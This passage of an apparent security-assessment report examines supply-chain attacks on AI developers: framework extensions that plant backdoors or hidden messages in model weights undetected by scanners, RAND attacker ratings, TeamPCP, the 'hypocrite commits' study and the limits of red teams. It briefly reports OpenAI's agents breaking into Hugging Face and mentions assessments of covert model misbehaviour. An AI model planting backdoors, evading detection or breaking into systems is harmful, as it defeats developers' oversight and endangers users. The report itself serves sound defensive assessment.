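Five malware scanners did not flag the extension as malicious. One had more than 3.6 million signatures of known malware, but none of the rules covered this type of attack, so the researchers rightly call the result a gap in coverage rather than a test of how well the scanners work. They also tried to detect the extension from summaries of the model's internal activity and timing, but the detector did no better than chance. In the backdoor experiment, the exported model had the same 49 operations and file size as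 a clean one.

The extension's code puts the backdoor or hidden message into the weights during training, so an assessor wouldn't find the cause by inspecting the client's training script, the exported model's structure or the source of ONNX Runtime. The assessor can list the extensions that each training job loads, ask who needs them and have the unneeded ones disabled. This won't show whether an approved extension is malicious, since legitimate ones also read and rewrite the model's data.

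Some attackers may not need an extension. Rahaman and colleagues cite work by Gao and colleagues in which an ordinary Python dependency accessed a machine-learning program's memory, planted backdoors and stole weights. The inventory of dependencies is therefore a better starting point than a list of packages that obviously take part in training.

### From the laboratory to real incidents

In all these experiments the researchers installed the altered code themselves, so they did not have to get it past a project's reviewers or onto a victim's machine. Most of the models were small. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used two graphics cards, and the largest models in the *(A)iSpy* experiments had seven or eight billion weights. The results show that the methods work, but not how reliably they would in a leading company's training run, which may involve thousands of chips and engineers who investigate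 any odd change in the loss.

Most of the real incidents that researchers cite as precedents are not known to have involved altering a framework to change what a model learns or how it answers. For example, *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) lists the theft of SSH keys through a PyTorch dependency, flaws in Hugging Face's transformers library and attacks on build systems, while Rahaman and colleagues cite LiteLLM and XZ Utils.

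The closest real case is probably the ByteDance intern's attack on training jobs. The intern interfered with training rather than stealing credentials, so sabotage of this general kind has happened. But the intern was an insider working on the company's own systems and did not have to tamper with a public framework.

The shortage of reported cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Stolen keys are often discovered when somebody uses them, but a company whose model gave a few strange answers might blame bad data or chance. An assessor can tell a client that these attacks work in experiments and that their use through a public framework has not been established. A clean malware scan and network logs that show nothing unusual are not enough to determine whether one of the client's own models has already been tampered with.

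## Rating who could carry out such an attack

The attacks described so far took very different amounts of effort. Whoever uploaded the fake torchtriton package needed little more than a free PyPI account, while the person or people behind the name Jia Tan worked on XZ Utils for more than two years. An assessor needs a way to compare attackers to decide which ones a client should prepare for. RAND's study of weight theft, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), provides one by sorting attacking operations into five classes, called operational capacities, and estimating how likely each class is to succeed with each of 38 methods.

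### Five classes of operation

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority or untargeted attacks |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
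| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, with a state's support | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The classes describe operations rather than organisations. A capable criminal group that attacks at random counts as OC2, but the same group may reach OC3 when it focuses on one company. Most state operations are OC4, and RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

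OC3 includes both insiders and criminal syndicates because RAND judged that a robust defence against either takes a similar investment. A disgruntled employee has much less money and skill than a syndicate but already has access.

### The 2024 scores

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of leading AI companies. It showed them draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops to debate the results. Each score stands for the probability that a single operation succeeds. A score of 1 means up to 20%, 2 means 20% to 40%, 3 means 40% to 60%, 4 means 60% to 80%, and 5 means more than 80%.

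| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional compromise of the machine-learning supply chain | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Third-party code and infrastructure in the victim's codebase | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Existing vulnerabilities in machine-learning software and hardware | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Suppliers with access to the victim's information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
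| Backdoors in the algorithms, protocols or products that control access | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A tampered framework fits either of the first two rows, which have the same scores. One skilled professional would have a 20% to 40% chance of success, and ten experienced criminals would have a 60% to 80% chance. RAND treats a method as feasible for a class of attacker if the score is above 1, so a company that wants protection from OC2 attackers has to consider tampered code.

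The low scores for access-control backdoors reflect how hard it is to weaken a widely used security product. According to RAND, few organisations have enough influence over standards or infrastructure to do it, apart from a small number of states and a somewhat larger number of big technology companies. The CIA did it by secretly owning the encryption company Crypto AG jointly with German intelligence and weakening its devices.

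The XZ Utils backdoor could be rated under either of two rows. It would have bypassed a server's login, as an access-control backdoor does, but it also arrived in third-party code. RAND acknowledges that these methods overlap, yet for an OC3 attacker one row gives a probability of at most 20% and the other gives 60% to 80%. An assessor who quotes a score should therefore name the row and explain the choice.

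### How far to trust a score

RAND assumed the victim was an average technology company with only commonly available security. A leading AI developer should be harder to attack, though an assessor would need to confirm this.

Nevo and colleagues count an operation as successful if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if other steps remain. The chance of success can therefore be higher than the chance of getting the weights. If tampered code has a 70% chance of giving an attacker a useful foothold, and the attacker then needs two more steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of getting the weights is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 18%. The scores do not cover sabotage of a model.

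RAND is inconsistent about whose chances it estimated. In its detailed instructions, each score represents the most capable actor in the class, but the note below the scores refers to an "arbitrary actor". The instructions are probably the better guide, since RAND also gave their definitions to the experts. If so, a typical member of the class would do worse than the score implies.

The experts also disagreed widely about supply-chain attacks, and on attacks specific to AI most of them agreed only that the uncertainty was substantial. They agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about states. Most commented on fewer than half of the methods, and RAND describes each score as a rough centre of opinion rather than a calculated average. RAND also marked machine-learning supply-chain compromise as a method that could change very quickly.

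The scores for states may be too low. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state can also reuse tools and access it has already paid for, so its next attack may cost much less than the first.

### From one attempt to several

A score covers one operation, but a popular framework may attract many. Suppose five OC2 attackers each have a 30% chance of succeeding, the middle of the range for a score of 2. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so there is about an 83% chance that at least one succeeds. That chance would be 67% if each attempt had a 20% chance, and 92% if each had a 40% chance.

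Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, partly because attackers who choose the same company face the same defences. Suppose an attack works 50% of the time on the half of companies that control their dependencies poorly, and 10% of the time on the rest. The average is still 30%, but the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 97% at a company with poor controls and 41% at one with better controls. Those average 69%, compared with 83% if the attempts were independent. An assessor who has examined the client's controls can say which kind of company it resembles, which is more useful than either average.

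Attempts can also depend on the same lucky break. According to Flare's *Unmasking TeamPCP* (2026), a single stolen token let TeamPCP poison five software ecosystems in five days in March. If five attacks all need one token that has a 30% chance of working, the chance of at least one success is only 30%, but if the token works, all five can succeed.

Defenders also react. PyPI quarantined two TeamPCP campaigns in quick succession, and the security instructor Kenneth Hartman suggested that this may have made further attacks on PyPI harder, according to Help Net Security's *TeamPCP's attack spree slows, but threat escalates with ransomware pivot* (2026). The 83% figure fairly illustrates how moderate risks add up, but it is not a forecast.

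### RAND's second look

RAND's related study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), examines the theft of research ideas, such as a more efficient way to train a model. Its experts considered software supply-chain attacks feasible for every class of attacker, including OC1. RAND explains that these attacks, such as dependency confusion and poisoned open-source components, require little technical skill and succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes. Hardware tampering still looked much harder for OC1 and OC2.

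This rating and the OC1 score of 1 in 2024 measure different things, so the gap between them does not by itself show a sharp change. In the later study, the experts gave yes-or-no answers, which RAND combined and converted to a five-point scale. RAND did not publish a table of the results. A research idea can also fit in a few lines of code, so an attacker needs to steal very little. Only one of the 20 participants had expertise in supply-chain attacks.

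The later study still deserves weight because its experts gave their judgments at a workshop in May 2025, before the attacks of 2026, and those attacks mostly support what they said.

### Lone operators

Khan and Stawinski had about the resources of an OC2 operation when they gained control of PyTorch's build machines in 2023. They were a team of two with no inside access. They stopped before publishing anything harmful, so they demonstrated the access but not the whole attack.

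The torchtriton attack of 2022 may have needed even less, as it was within an OC1 budget, although nobody has established who was responsible or how skilled they were. It may not have met RAND's definition of success, because there is no public evidence that anyone used the stolen keys to obtain a model's weights.

These cases support the 2026 view that one person can get malicious code onto AI developers' machines, but they do not establish that one person could carry out the next steps of an attack.

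### TeamPCP

TeamPCP is the best-documented criminal group to have attacked AI software in this way. *TeamPCP Traced Back to 2020 Cryptojacking Operation* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Oligo linked the group to equipment used since 2020 to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. The group's early targets included exposed control panels for the Ray framework. Help Net Security dates the group's first work on automated supply-chain attacks to 2025.

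The March 2026 campaign depended heavily on a failed clean-up at Aqua Security, which makes the Trivy scanner. After an earlier theft, Aqua replaced its credentials but did not cancel all the old ones at the same time. The replacement took a few days, and Aqua said the attacker could have used a still-valid token to copy the new secrets, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*. The attackers then hit Trivy, Checkmarx, LiteLLM and Telnyx within nine days.

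*Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) reports that Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, on 26 August. The charges are allegations, and police did not rule out further arrests. The victims included GitHub and the European Commission. iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group* reports police estimates that the campaign exposed more than 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data, and that clean-up could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Police also estimate that more than 1,000 organisations were potentially compromised.

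Police called the syndicate sophisticated at the press conference transcribed in ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026). It probably falls between RAND's OC2 and OC3. It had years of experience and its own equipment, as an OC3 operation would, but it spread malware widely instead of pursuing one company, which RAND would usually class as OC2. Its success makes the OC3 score of 4 look reasonable and suggests that the OC2 score of 2 may be low. Nobody can calculate a success rate from these attacks, because the group's failures are mostly unknown.

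TeamPCP also made other attackers more capable. In March a new ransomware operation called Vect announced a partnership with the group, and Hartman reported the first confirmed use of Vect's ransomware with credentials from TeamPCP. Vicens reports in *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* that, according to an FBI advisory in July, criminals later extorted some of the affected businesses. Another campaign, PCPJack, broke into the same kinds of cloud systems and removed TeamPCP's tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *PCPJack Campaign Boots TeamPCP Off Compromised Machines* reports that a researcher at the security company SentinelOne thinks a former TeamPCP member may be behind it.

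RAND's definitions of OC1 and OC2 operations, and of OC3 operations by outsiders, assume that the attackers start with no access to the victim. The trade in stolen keys weakens that assumption, because an amateur who buys a working key from a more capable group starts with access. An assessor should ask whether the client has replaced every credential that was on a machine with a bad release, because someone other than the thief may eventually use a stolen key.

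The arrests have not removed the threat. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, told Otto that the conditions that produced TeamPCP remain and that another group like it will follow.

### What happened to Mercor

Mercor recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM attack, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* (Nolan, 2026). *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) lists it as the first victim to officially confirm a breach.

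Much of the rest is uncertain. The extortion gang Lapsus$ said it had taken Mercor's data and published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan reports that the gang claimed to have up to four terabytes, while The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* puts the claim at hundreds of gigabytes. It was unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data, and Mercor did not answer questions about the claims. Unconfirmed reports said the breach had exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. Meta stopped working with Mercor, according to the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary.

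For a large AI developer, the relevant row in this case is the one for suppliers with access to information, where RAND gave OC3 a score of only 2. Even a developer that never installed LiteLLM may have had data at a company that did. The assessor should ask which outside companies hold the client's training data or project plans, and whether those companies have answered the same questions about their packages.

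Attackers also target AI developers' own packages. In May, self-copying malware called "mini Shai-Hulud" hit a library published by the French AI company Mistral, according to Otto. Flare linked the malware's command server to one of the men later charged.

### States and insiders

North Korea is the state most often associated with attacks on package indexes. Security researchers have repeatedly attributed malicious packages on npm and PyPI to groups working for it. These packages often target software developers and people who hold cryptocurrency. The attributions rest largely on technical clues, so they are weaker evidence than a confession or a conviction. North Korea also seems to have the means for such attacks. RAND repeats a 2015 estimate that the country spends 10% to 20% of its military budget, or about $400 million to $800 million, on cyber operations.

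Publishing a malicious package does not require a state's resources, so these cases provide little evidence about the most capable attackers. Two other operations provide more, and both reached a chosen victim through things the victim had bought. RAND cites reports that the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment on its way to Syria's telecommunications company, added malware and sent it on. In the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme, the attackers set up front companies and first broke into five suppliers.

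A state may not need to plant anything in PyTorch if it can find an accidental flaw before anyone else does. RAND found in 2017 that the median time between an attacker discovering such a flaw and an outsider detecting it is five years.

Insiders such as the ByteDance intern can attack without going through a public framework, and RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk. RAND gave OC3 attackers a score of 4 for bribery, compared with 1 for placing an agent in a job at the company. Those scores concern the client's own staff, but the maintainers of a small package can also be bribed, and the client cannot vet them.

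### Four separate abilities

An attacker who wants cloud passwords mainly has to get malicious code published. One who wants to sabotage a particular company's model also has to reach that company, stay hidden during training and change the model without visibly damaging it. A single score can't show these differences, so it helps to list the public evidence for each ability.

| Attacker | Getting code published | Reaching a chosen victim | Staying hidden for months | Altering a model's behaviour |
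|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers | Gained the necessary access at PyTorch and TensorFlow | Not attempted | Not attempted | Yes, in laboratories |
| TeamPCP | Yes, repeatedly | Only by broad features such as location | Not with its malicious Python releases, which lasted hours | No known case |
| Whoever was behind "Jia Tan" | Yes | Possible by design, but no known use | The false identity lasted 29 months and the backdoor about five weeks | No known case |
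| States | Yes, if the attributions to North Korea are right | Yes, through equipment and suppliers | Yes, through products they controlled | No known case |
| Insiders | Not needed | Yes, their own employer | Depends on their access | Interfered with training at ByteDance |

Getting code published is clearly the most common ability, and the evidence extends down to small groups and perhaps individuals.

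TeamPCP infected whoever installed its packages. It could sort victims afterwards, and researchers at Aikido found code that wiped machines in Iran. But no public evidence shows that the group set out to reach Mercor. An attacker who wants one particular AI company could publish a package that only its engineers are likely to install, or write code that stays inactive elsewhere. The XZ backdoor allowed more precise targeting, because the holder of the private key could have chosen which server to enter.

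Long concealment is rarer among known cases, and the best examples come from outside machine learning. TETRA, a radio system used by police forces, had an export version with deliberately weakened encryption from 1995, and the public did not learn of it until 2023. The table makes defenders look more successful than they are, because it cannot include attacks that are still hidden.

No publicly known attacker has used all four abilities together to attack an AI developer through a public framework. An OC4 or OC5 operation could probably do so, since it can employ specialists in each. A criminal group may lack the motive as much as the skill, because stolen credentials are easier to sell than a subtly damaged model.

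An assessor can fill in a similar table for the client. A client mainly concerned about stolen keys should prepare for attackers from OC1 upwards. A client worried about a hidden change to one important model should concentrate on insiders and states, and record that this judgement rests on very few cases.

### When a state can give orders

The classes rate attackers by their people, money and skill. A government may also have legal power over a supplier, which can replace all three. If it can order a company to change its software secretly, it does not need to steal a credential or deceive a reviewer. The company's own staff would build the altered release and sign it with the genuine key, so a customer who checked the signature would find nothing wrong.

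Nevo and colleagues mostly leave this out. They assume a foreign state is trying to steal weights secretly, but they do warn that protection will be significantly harder for companies in countries whose intelligence services have used state power for operations at home.

A government could also know about a vulnerability in a framework before the framework's maintainers do. RAND describes a Chinese law that requires people to report newly discovered vulnerabilities to the state before they tell the company responsible, and cites reports that the state has used such information in attacks. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret for its own use.

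No government is publicly known to have ordered a change to a machine-learning framework. Open-source development makes such an order harder to carry out secretly, because outsiders can read the source, but compiled packages and closed components such as chip software give less protection. The assessor should record legal exposure separately from the OC rating, noting each critical supplier's country, where it builds its releases and who holds the signing keys. The client's lawyers can then advise on what the relevant governments could demand and whether the supplier would be free to disclose it.

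### Whether AI lowers the skill required

Attackers already use AI. The malware in the August 2025 attack on the build tool Nx used AI programs on victims' machines to look for valuable files. It is less clear how far AI has reduced the skill an attacker needs. The main accounts of TeamPCP's campaign attribute its success to a misconfigured job, credentials that still worked after a clean-up, and customers who installed new releases automatically. An attacker could have exploited all of these without AI. Either AI assistance or ordinary automation could explain the campaign's speed.

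RAND's studies are based on expert judgement, not measurements. In 2024 RAND expected AI to improve many kinds of attack and suspected that personalised phishing would be among the first, because language models were already automating it. Phishing matters here because a maintainer's password may be enough to publish a release. The 2026 study also covers the risk that a company's own AI tools could give attackers a way in. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase might reveal restricted material to someone who should not see it.

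AI also makes the classes less stable, because RAND defines them by people, time and money. If one person with AI agents can do the work of several programmers, an operation with an OC2 budget may achieve what used to take an OC3 team. The effect probably differs between the four abilities. AI can help an attacker write malicious code and adapt it to a particular framework, but it cannot supply a government's legal powers or physical access to equipment in transit.

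The 2024 scores are therefore more likely to be too low than too high for attackers with few resources. An assessor can allow for this by repeating the rating with each attacker moved up one class. For third-party code, that raises an amateur's chance from at most 20% to between 20% and 40%, and a lone professional's to between 60% and 80%. If the client's defences are adequate under the first rating but not the second, the assessor should say so in the report to the client.

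## Why a standard red-team engagement cannot run the attack

Once a company has decided which attackers to prepare for, it can hire a red team to imitate them. Sella Nevo, whose team wrote RAND's study of weight theft, argues for this in Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). Nevo says nobody has a good way to establish from first principles that a system is secure, and a single badly written line of code could undermine all its defences. Talented people who try to reach the weights may find that line.

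A red team can't fully reproduce an attack like the ones on XZ Utils or LiteLLM. It has no permission to attack the upstream project, a malicious release would endanger other users, and its time, staff and tools are limited. Its contract may also reward the wrong behaviour. Some of these obstacles are much harder to overcome than others.

### Permission

A red team works under rules of engagement, an agreement about what it may attack and how. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes et al., 2025) counts formal rules among the strengths of established security red teams because they make testers and clients accountable to each other. The client can authorise attacks on its own laptops, networks and training machines, but not on PyTorch's repository, PyPI's servers or a volunteer maintainer's email account. Breaking into those without their owners' permission would ordinarily be illegal,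 even if the client had agreed to it.

The team could set up an imitation of the project from PyTorch's public source and build files, then attack that. This might reveal a badly configured job, but it would not show whether the real reviewers read changes carefully or whether a forgotten token still works.

The legal position is less clear if the team doesn't break into anything. Open-source projects invite changes from strangers, so a tester could submit a flawed one and see whether reviewers notice. Two researchers did this to Linux in 2020.

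### Harm to other users

A malicious release reaches everyone who installs the package, as the LiteLLM releases did in March 2026. If a red team published a harmless imitation that did nothing except report back from the client's own machines, it would still put unauthorised code on thousands of strangers' computers. Security firms would probably raise the alarm within hours, and PyPI might quarantine the whole project. Other companies would have to replace their keys, because they couldn't safely rely on the red team's assurance that the code was harmless, given that the uploader of the fake torchtriton package also claimed good intentions.

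This is the strongest obstacle, because the client can accept risks to itself but not on behalf of people who have never heard of the test. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets rules for testing banks and other financial firms, warns that tests on live systems can cause crashes and the loss or disclosure of data. A bank can prepare for those dangers because it knows about the test.

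A team can avoid harming other users by giving the tampered package only to the client. This tests the client's defences, but not whether the upstream project would have stopped the package.

### The "hypocrite commits" study

In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested Linux kernel reviewers without asking them. They wanted to know whether a stranger could get a vulnerability approved by hiding it in a small, useful-looking fix, which they called a "hypocrite commit".

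Their method relied on what they called immature vulnerabilities, where existing code meets some of the conditions for a flaw but not all of them. In a "use after free" flaw, for example, a program releases a piece of memory and then goes on using it, which an attacker may be able to exploit. If the existing code contains only the release or only the later use, it doesn't yet have the flaw, but a change of a few lines can add the missing part. A reviewer who reads only those lines may see nothing wrong.

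Wu and Lu's tools found 921 places in the kernel that might lack only the release and 4,657 that might lack only the use. Within a week, one researcher ran the tools, read through 100 of each kind, and chose three.

In August 2020 the researchers emailed the kernel developers from an anonymous Gmail account and proposed three changes, each less than five lines long. Each change fixed a real minor bug but also completed a vulnerability. If a maintainer replied that a change looked good, the researchers immediately disclosed the flaw, asked the maintainer not to apply the change, and supplied a correct version. None of the flawed changes entered the kernel.

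How well the reviewers did is less clear. Wu and Lu's description implies that maintainers approved all three changes before learning of the flaws. But the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) counts four submissions, one of them valid, and says they were stopped before passing review. The accounts are compatible if "stopped" includes changes that the researchers withdrew. Three or four submissions are too few to estimate how often a planted flaw would succeed.

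The study's best-known figure, that maintainers catch only about 19% of certain flaws, comes from past submissions rather than from this experiment. Wu and Lu collected use-after-free flaws that other people had submitted between 2015 and August 2020, and divided the number caught in review by the total caught and missed. The 19% applies to flaws that depend on two parts of the kernel running at the same time, which were the hardest type to catch. The researchers could count a missed flaw only if somebody later found it, so the true rate may be lower.

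This historical analysis is more useful to an assessor than the experiment, and it deceived nobody. In one case, a change that seemed to clean up correctly after an error created a vulnerability that stayed in the kernel for five years. Wu and Lu found 138 publicly listed vulnerabilities introduced by small fixes like this one. An assessor could study PyTorch's past changes in the same way without wasting reviewers' time.

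### The ban and the withdrawal

Wu and Lu did not consider the work to be research on people, so they asked the university's ethics board for approval only after the paper's abstract had drawn criticism. The board exempted the study. In *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)* (Wu and Lu, 2020), they apologised for wasting maintainers' time but said they could not think of a better method.

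The dispute became much worse in April 2021 because of a different set of changes. Aditya Pakki, another Minnesota researcher, submitted a faulty one on 6 April, and kernel developers questioned and rejected it within two days. On 20 April Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, accused the university of knowingly submitting invalid changes, according to the Linux news site LWN. He then banned the whole university from contributing. On 21 April the University of Minnesota's computer science department suspended the research, which it announced in its *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021).

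The University of Minnesota later said the April changes were poor work submitted in good faith. By then the kernel developers had reason to doubt anything from the university, because a clumsy fix can look the same as a hypocrite commit.

Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper on 26 April, after a leading security conference had accepted it. They wrote that they should have obtained approval from the community's leaders beforehand, and that they didn't want to benefit from an improper study or have other researchers copy it.

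The kernel developers then had to recheck the university's earlier contributions. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that they reviewed 435 changes and found 349 correct and 39 in need of repair. Most of the rest had already been fixed or no longer mattered. A reader's comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) notes that the official report thanked 85 developers for this work.

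An AI company that tried the same experiment on PyTorch would risk a similar ban on its own engineers, who could then no longer contribute fixes to software the company depends on. The experiment would also take up time that PyTorch's reviewers could spend looking for real attacks.

### Testing upstream with permission

The Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* now states that developers consent to receiving contributions made in good faith, but not intentionally flawed ones. Researchers may freely study public code and emails. To experiment on developers, they must tell each person involved everything about the study and get that person's explicit agreement.

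Full disclosure makes the test less realistic, because reviewers who expect a planted flaw will look harder. A project might ask its reviewers to agree to one unannounced test in the coming year, which would preserve some of the surprise, though the Linux rules might not allow even that. A project could still learn from an announced test, because a flaw that reviewers miss while looking for it would probably get past them on an ordinary day too.

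Bug bounties, in which a system's owner pays outsiders to report weaknesses, are the most practical way to test build systems. Khan and Stawinski took control of PyTorch's build machines in 2023 under Meta's bounty programme, so upstream testing can be legal and revealing. But they did not test whether PyTorch or its users would have noticed an altered package. Wu and Lu warn that a bounty could lead somebody to plant a flaw and then claim the reward for reporting it.

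The best approach for commercial suppliers may come from banking. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), certain financial firms must undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which a red team imitates attackers likely to target the firm. According to DORA TLPT, a reference site, the tests take place on live systems at least every three years, and the firm must identify the systems it has outsourced.

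DORA also provides for a different kind of test when an ordinary one could harm a supplier's other customers. According to Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*, the supplier and the financial firm may then agree in writing that the supplier will hire an outside tester itself. One designated firm directs this "pooled" test for several firms that use the supplier. The supplier can protect its other customers because it knows about the test and helps arrange it.

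This arrangement needs a supplier that can sign a contract and pay for a test. It could work for a cloud company or a chip maker. A volunteer who gives away a small Python library has no contract with the companies that install it, and has little reason to sign one. PyTorch, which has a foundation, falls between these cases. The EU rules cover financial firms, but several AI developers could voluntarily pay for a joint test of PyTorch's build system if the foundation agreed.

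### Weeks of testing against years of preparation

Under the EU rules, the red team's active work should last at least 12 weeks. Before that, gathering information about likely attackers typically takes about four weeks. Whoever was behind the name Jia Tan worked on XZ Utils for 29 months, about ten times the 12-week minimum. Twelve weeks after Tan's first message, the emails urging Collin to hand over control had not yet begun.

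Outside investigators at AI companies have sometimes had far less time. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three independent researchers investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they spent six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis, though they considered the agents less reliable than human researchers.

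Still, only some attacks take years. LiteLLM's October attacker took 11 days to go from the exposed key to a malicious release, and Wu and Lu took a week to prepare their flawed changes. A 12-week engagement is long enough to imitate much of this, including an attack with stolen credentials, though it may be too short to test infiltration.

A test result also becomes less useful over time. Nevo ridicules the idea that a company could let someone attack it for 30 minutes and then consider itself safe for five years. At PyTorch's usual release pace, around 19 new versions would appear between two tests held three years apart, and each could bring new dependencies.

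### Staff, tools and the law

No contractor can match the staff and budget of an OC5 operation, RAND's highest class, and Nevo says literally simulating such resources becomes implausible. The usual compromise is to give the testers some of the attacker's advantages at the start.

A state might bribe a maintainer, intercept equipment in the post or order a supplier to cooperate. Testers could not do these things even with a larger budget, because they have to stay within the law and ordinary ethics. The European Commission lists both, along with time and resources, among the limits on testers' work.

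Even ordinary testing expertise can be hard to find. The European Commission allows for exceptional cases in which a financial firm can't hire testers who meet all its criteria, but the firm must then reduce the extra risk. Nevo wants teams to combine technical attacks with physical break-ins and manipulation of staff. A team that also understands machine-learning frameworks would be even harder to find.

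A contractor can imitate small criminal groups such as TeamPCP without a state's resources. If a client mainly fears such groups, the testers' lack of permission is a bigger problem than their level of skill.

### What the team is paid for

Nevo has heard companies say that their red team always gets in, but that they always detect it. This is less reassuring if the client judges the testers on whether they get in, because they then have no reason to work slowly and quietly. They might have avoided detection if the contract had rewarded it.

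The client can correct this by making part of the red team's payment depend on the team remaining undetected. It should also keep the test secret from its own security staff, who would otherwise be unusually alert. The European Commission recommends using code names and telling only a very small group of insiders about the test.

Pay also affects whether the team examines the client's software dependencies. Testers who have been promised a bonus for reaching the weights will take the easiest route. If a fake login page gets them there in two days, they have no reason to spend weeks studying how the client installs PyTorch. Their report may be excellent but contain nothing about dependencies. A client that wants to know about its dependencies should make testing them a separate goal, with its own time and budget.

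Nevo argues that governments and the public need a third-party team if they are to trust the test results, since employees have an interest in declaring their own company secure.

All these problems are fairly easy to solve, because the client writes the contract.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose a red team tests 1,000 companies, 100 of which have a serious weakness in how they accept outside software, and the team never raises a false alarm.

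If the test catches the weakness 5% of the time, it finds five of the 100 affected companies. The other 95 get a clean report, as do the 900 companies without the weakness. A company with a clean report then has a 95 in 995 chance of having the weakness, or about 9.5%, barely lower than the 10% chance before the test. If the test catches the weakness 80% of the time, only 20 affected companies get a clean report, and the chance falls to 20 in 920, or about 2.2%.

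| Chance that the test catches the weakness | Affected companies with a clean report | All companies with a clean report | Chance of a weakness after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 995 | 9.5% |
| 20% | 80 | 980 | 8.2% |
| 50% | 50 | 950 | 5.3% |
| 80% | 20 | 920 | 2.2% |

A red team's instructions can affect its catch rate much more than its skill does. Suppose a skilled team examines the supply chain in only one engagement out of ten, and finds the weakness half the time when it does. Its catch rate is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. A brilliant team that examines the supply chain equally rarely, but finds the weakness 90% of the time when it does, raises the rate only to 9%, and a clean report still leaves a 9.2% chance that the weakness is present. Instructing the original team to examine the supply chain every time raises the rate to 50% and lowers that chance to 5.3%.

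Repeating a weak test helps little. Five clean reports from independent tests, each with a 5% catch rate, would lower the chance from 10% to about 7.9%. Real tests are rarely independent, and if all five teams ignore dependencies for the same reason, the last four reports add no evidence.

Using both an AI red team and a security red team may leave the same gap. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams, which usually test a model's behaviour, and 69 on security red teams. None of the AI papers reported scanning systems or analysing them for vulnerabilities, and none of the security papers described a team exploiting an AI component. Published papers may not reflect commercial practice, but an attacker who alters PyTorch to change a model is compromising ordinary software to affect an AI system. A client could therefore get clean reports from both teams even though neither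 had considered this attack.

An assessor who receives a clean report should ask which routes the team tried, how long it spent on each and what stopped it. If the team never tried to exploit a dependency, the report provides no evidence about dependencies. A successful attack is much stronger evidence than a clean report, because one working route proves that a weakness exists.

### What outside assessors are examining

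AI companies have recently begun to let independent assessors work inside them, and a client may present this as proof that outsiders have checked its security. Anthropic pledged to give such assessors the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do likewise in September 2026. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they will examine the following:

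| Assessor | Subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it |
| METR | The alignment and monitoring of models, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended |
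| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

None of the scopes that ITPro, thezvi and Mother Jones describe mentions third-party software. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. The assessors can see some source code and training data, so they might come across signs of a tampered framework, but the published descriptions don't include a search for them. An assessor of supply-chain security shouldn't count these assessments as evidence about the client's dependencies.

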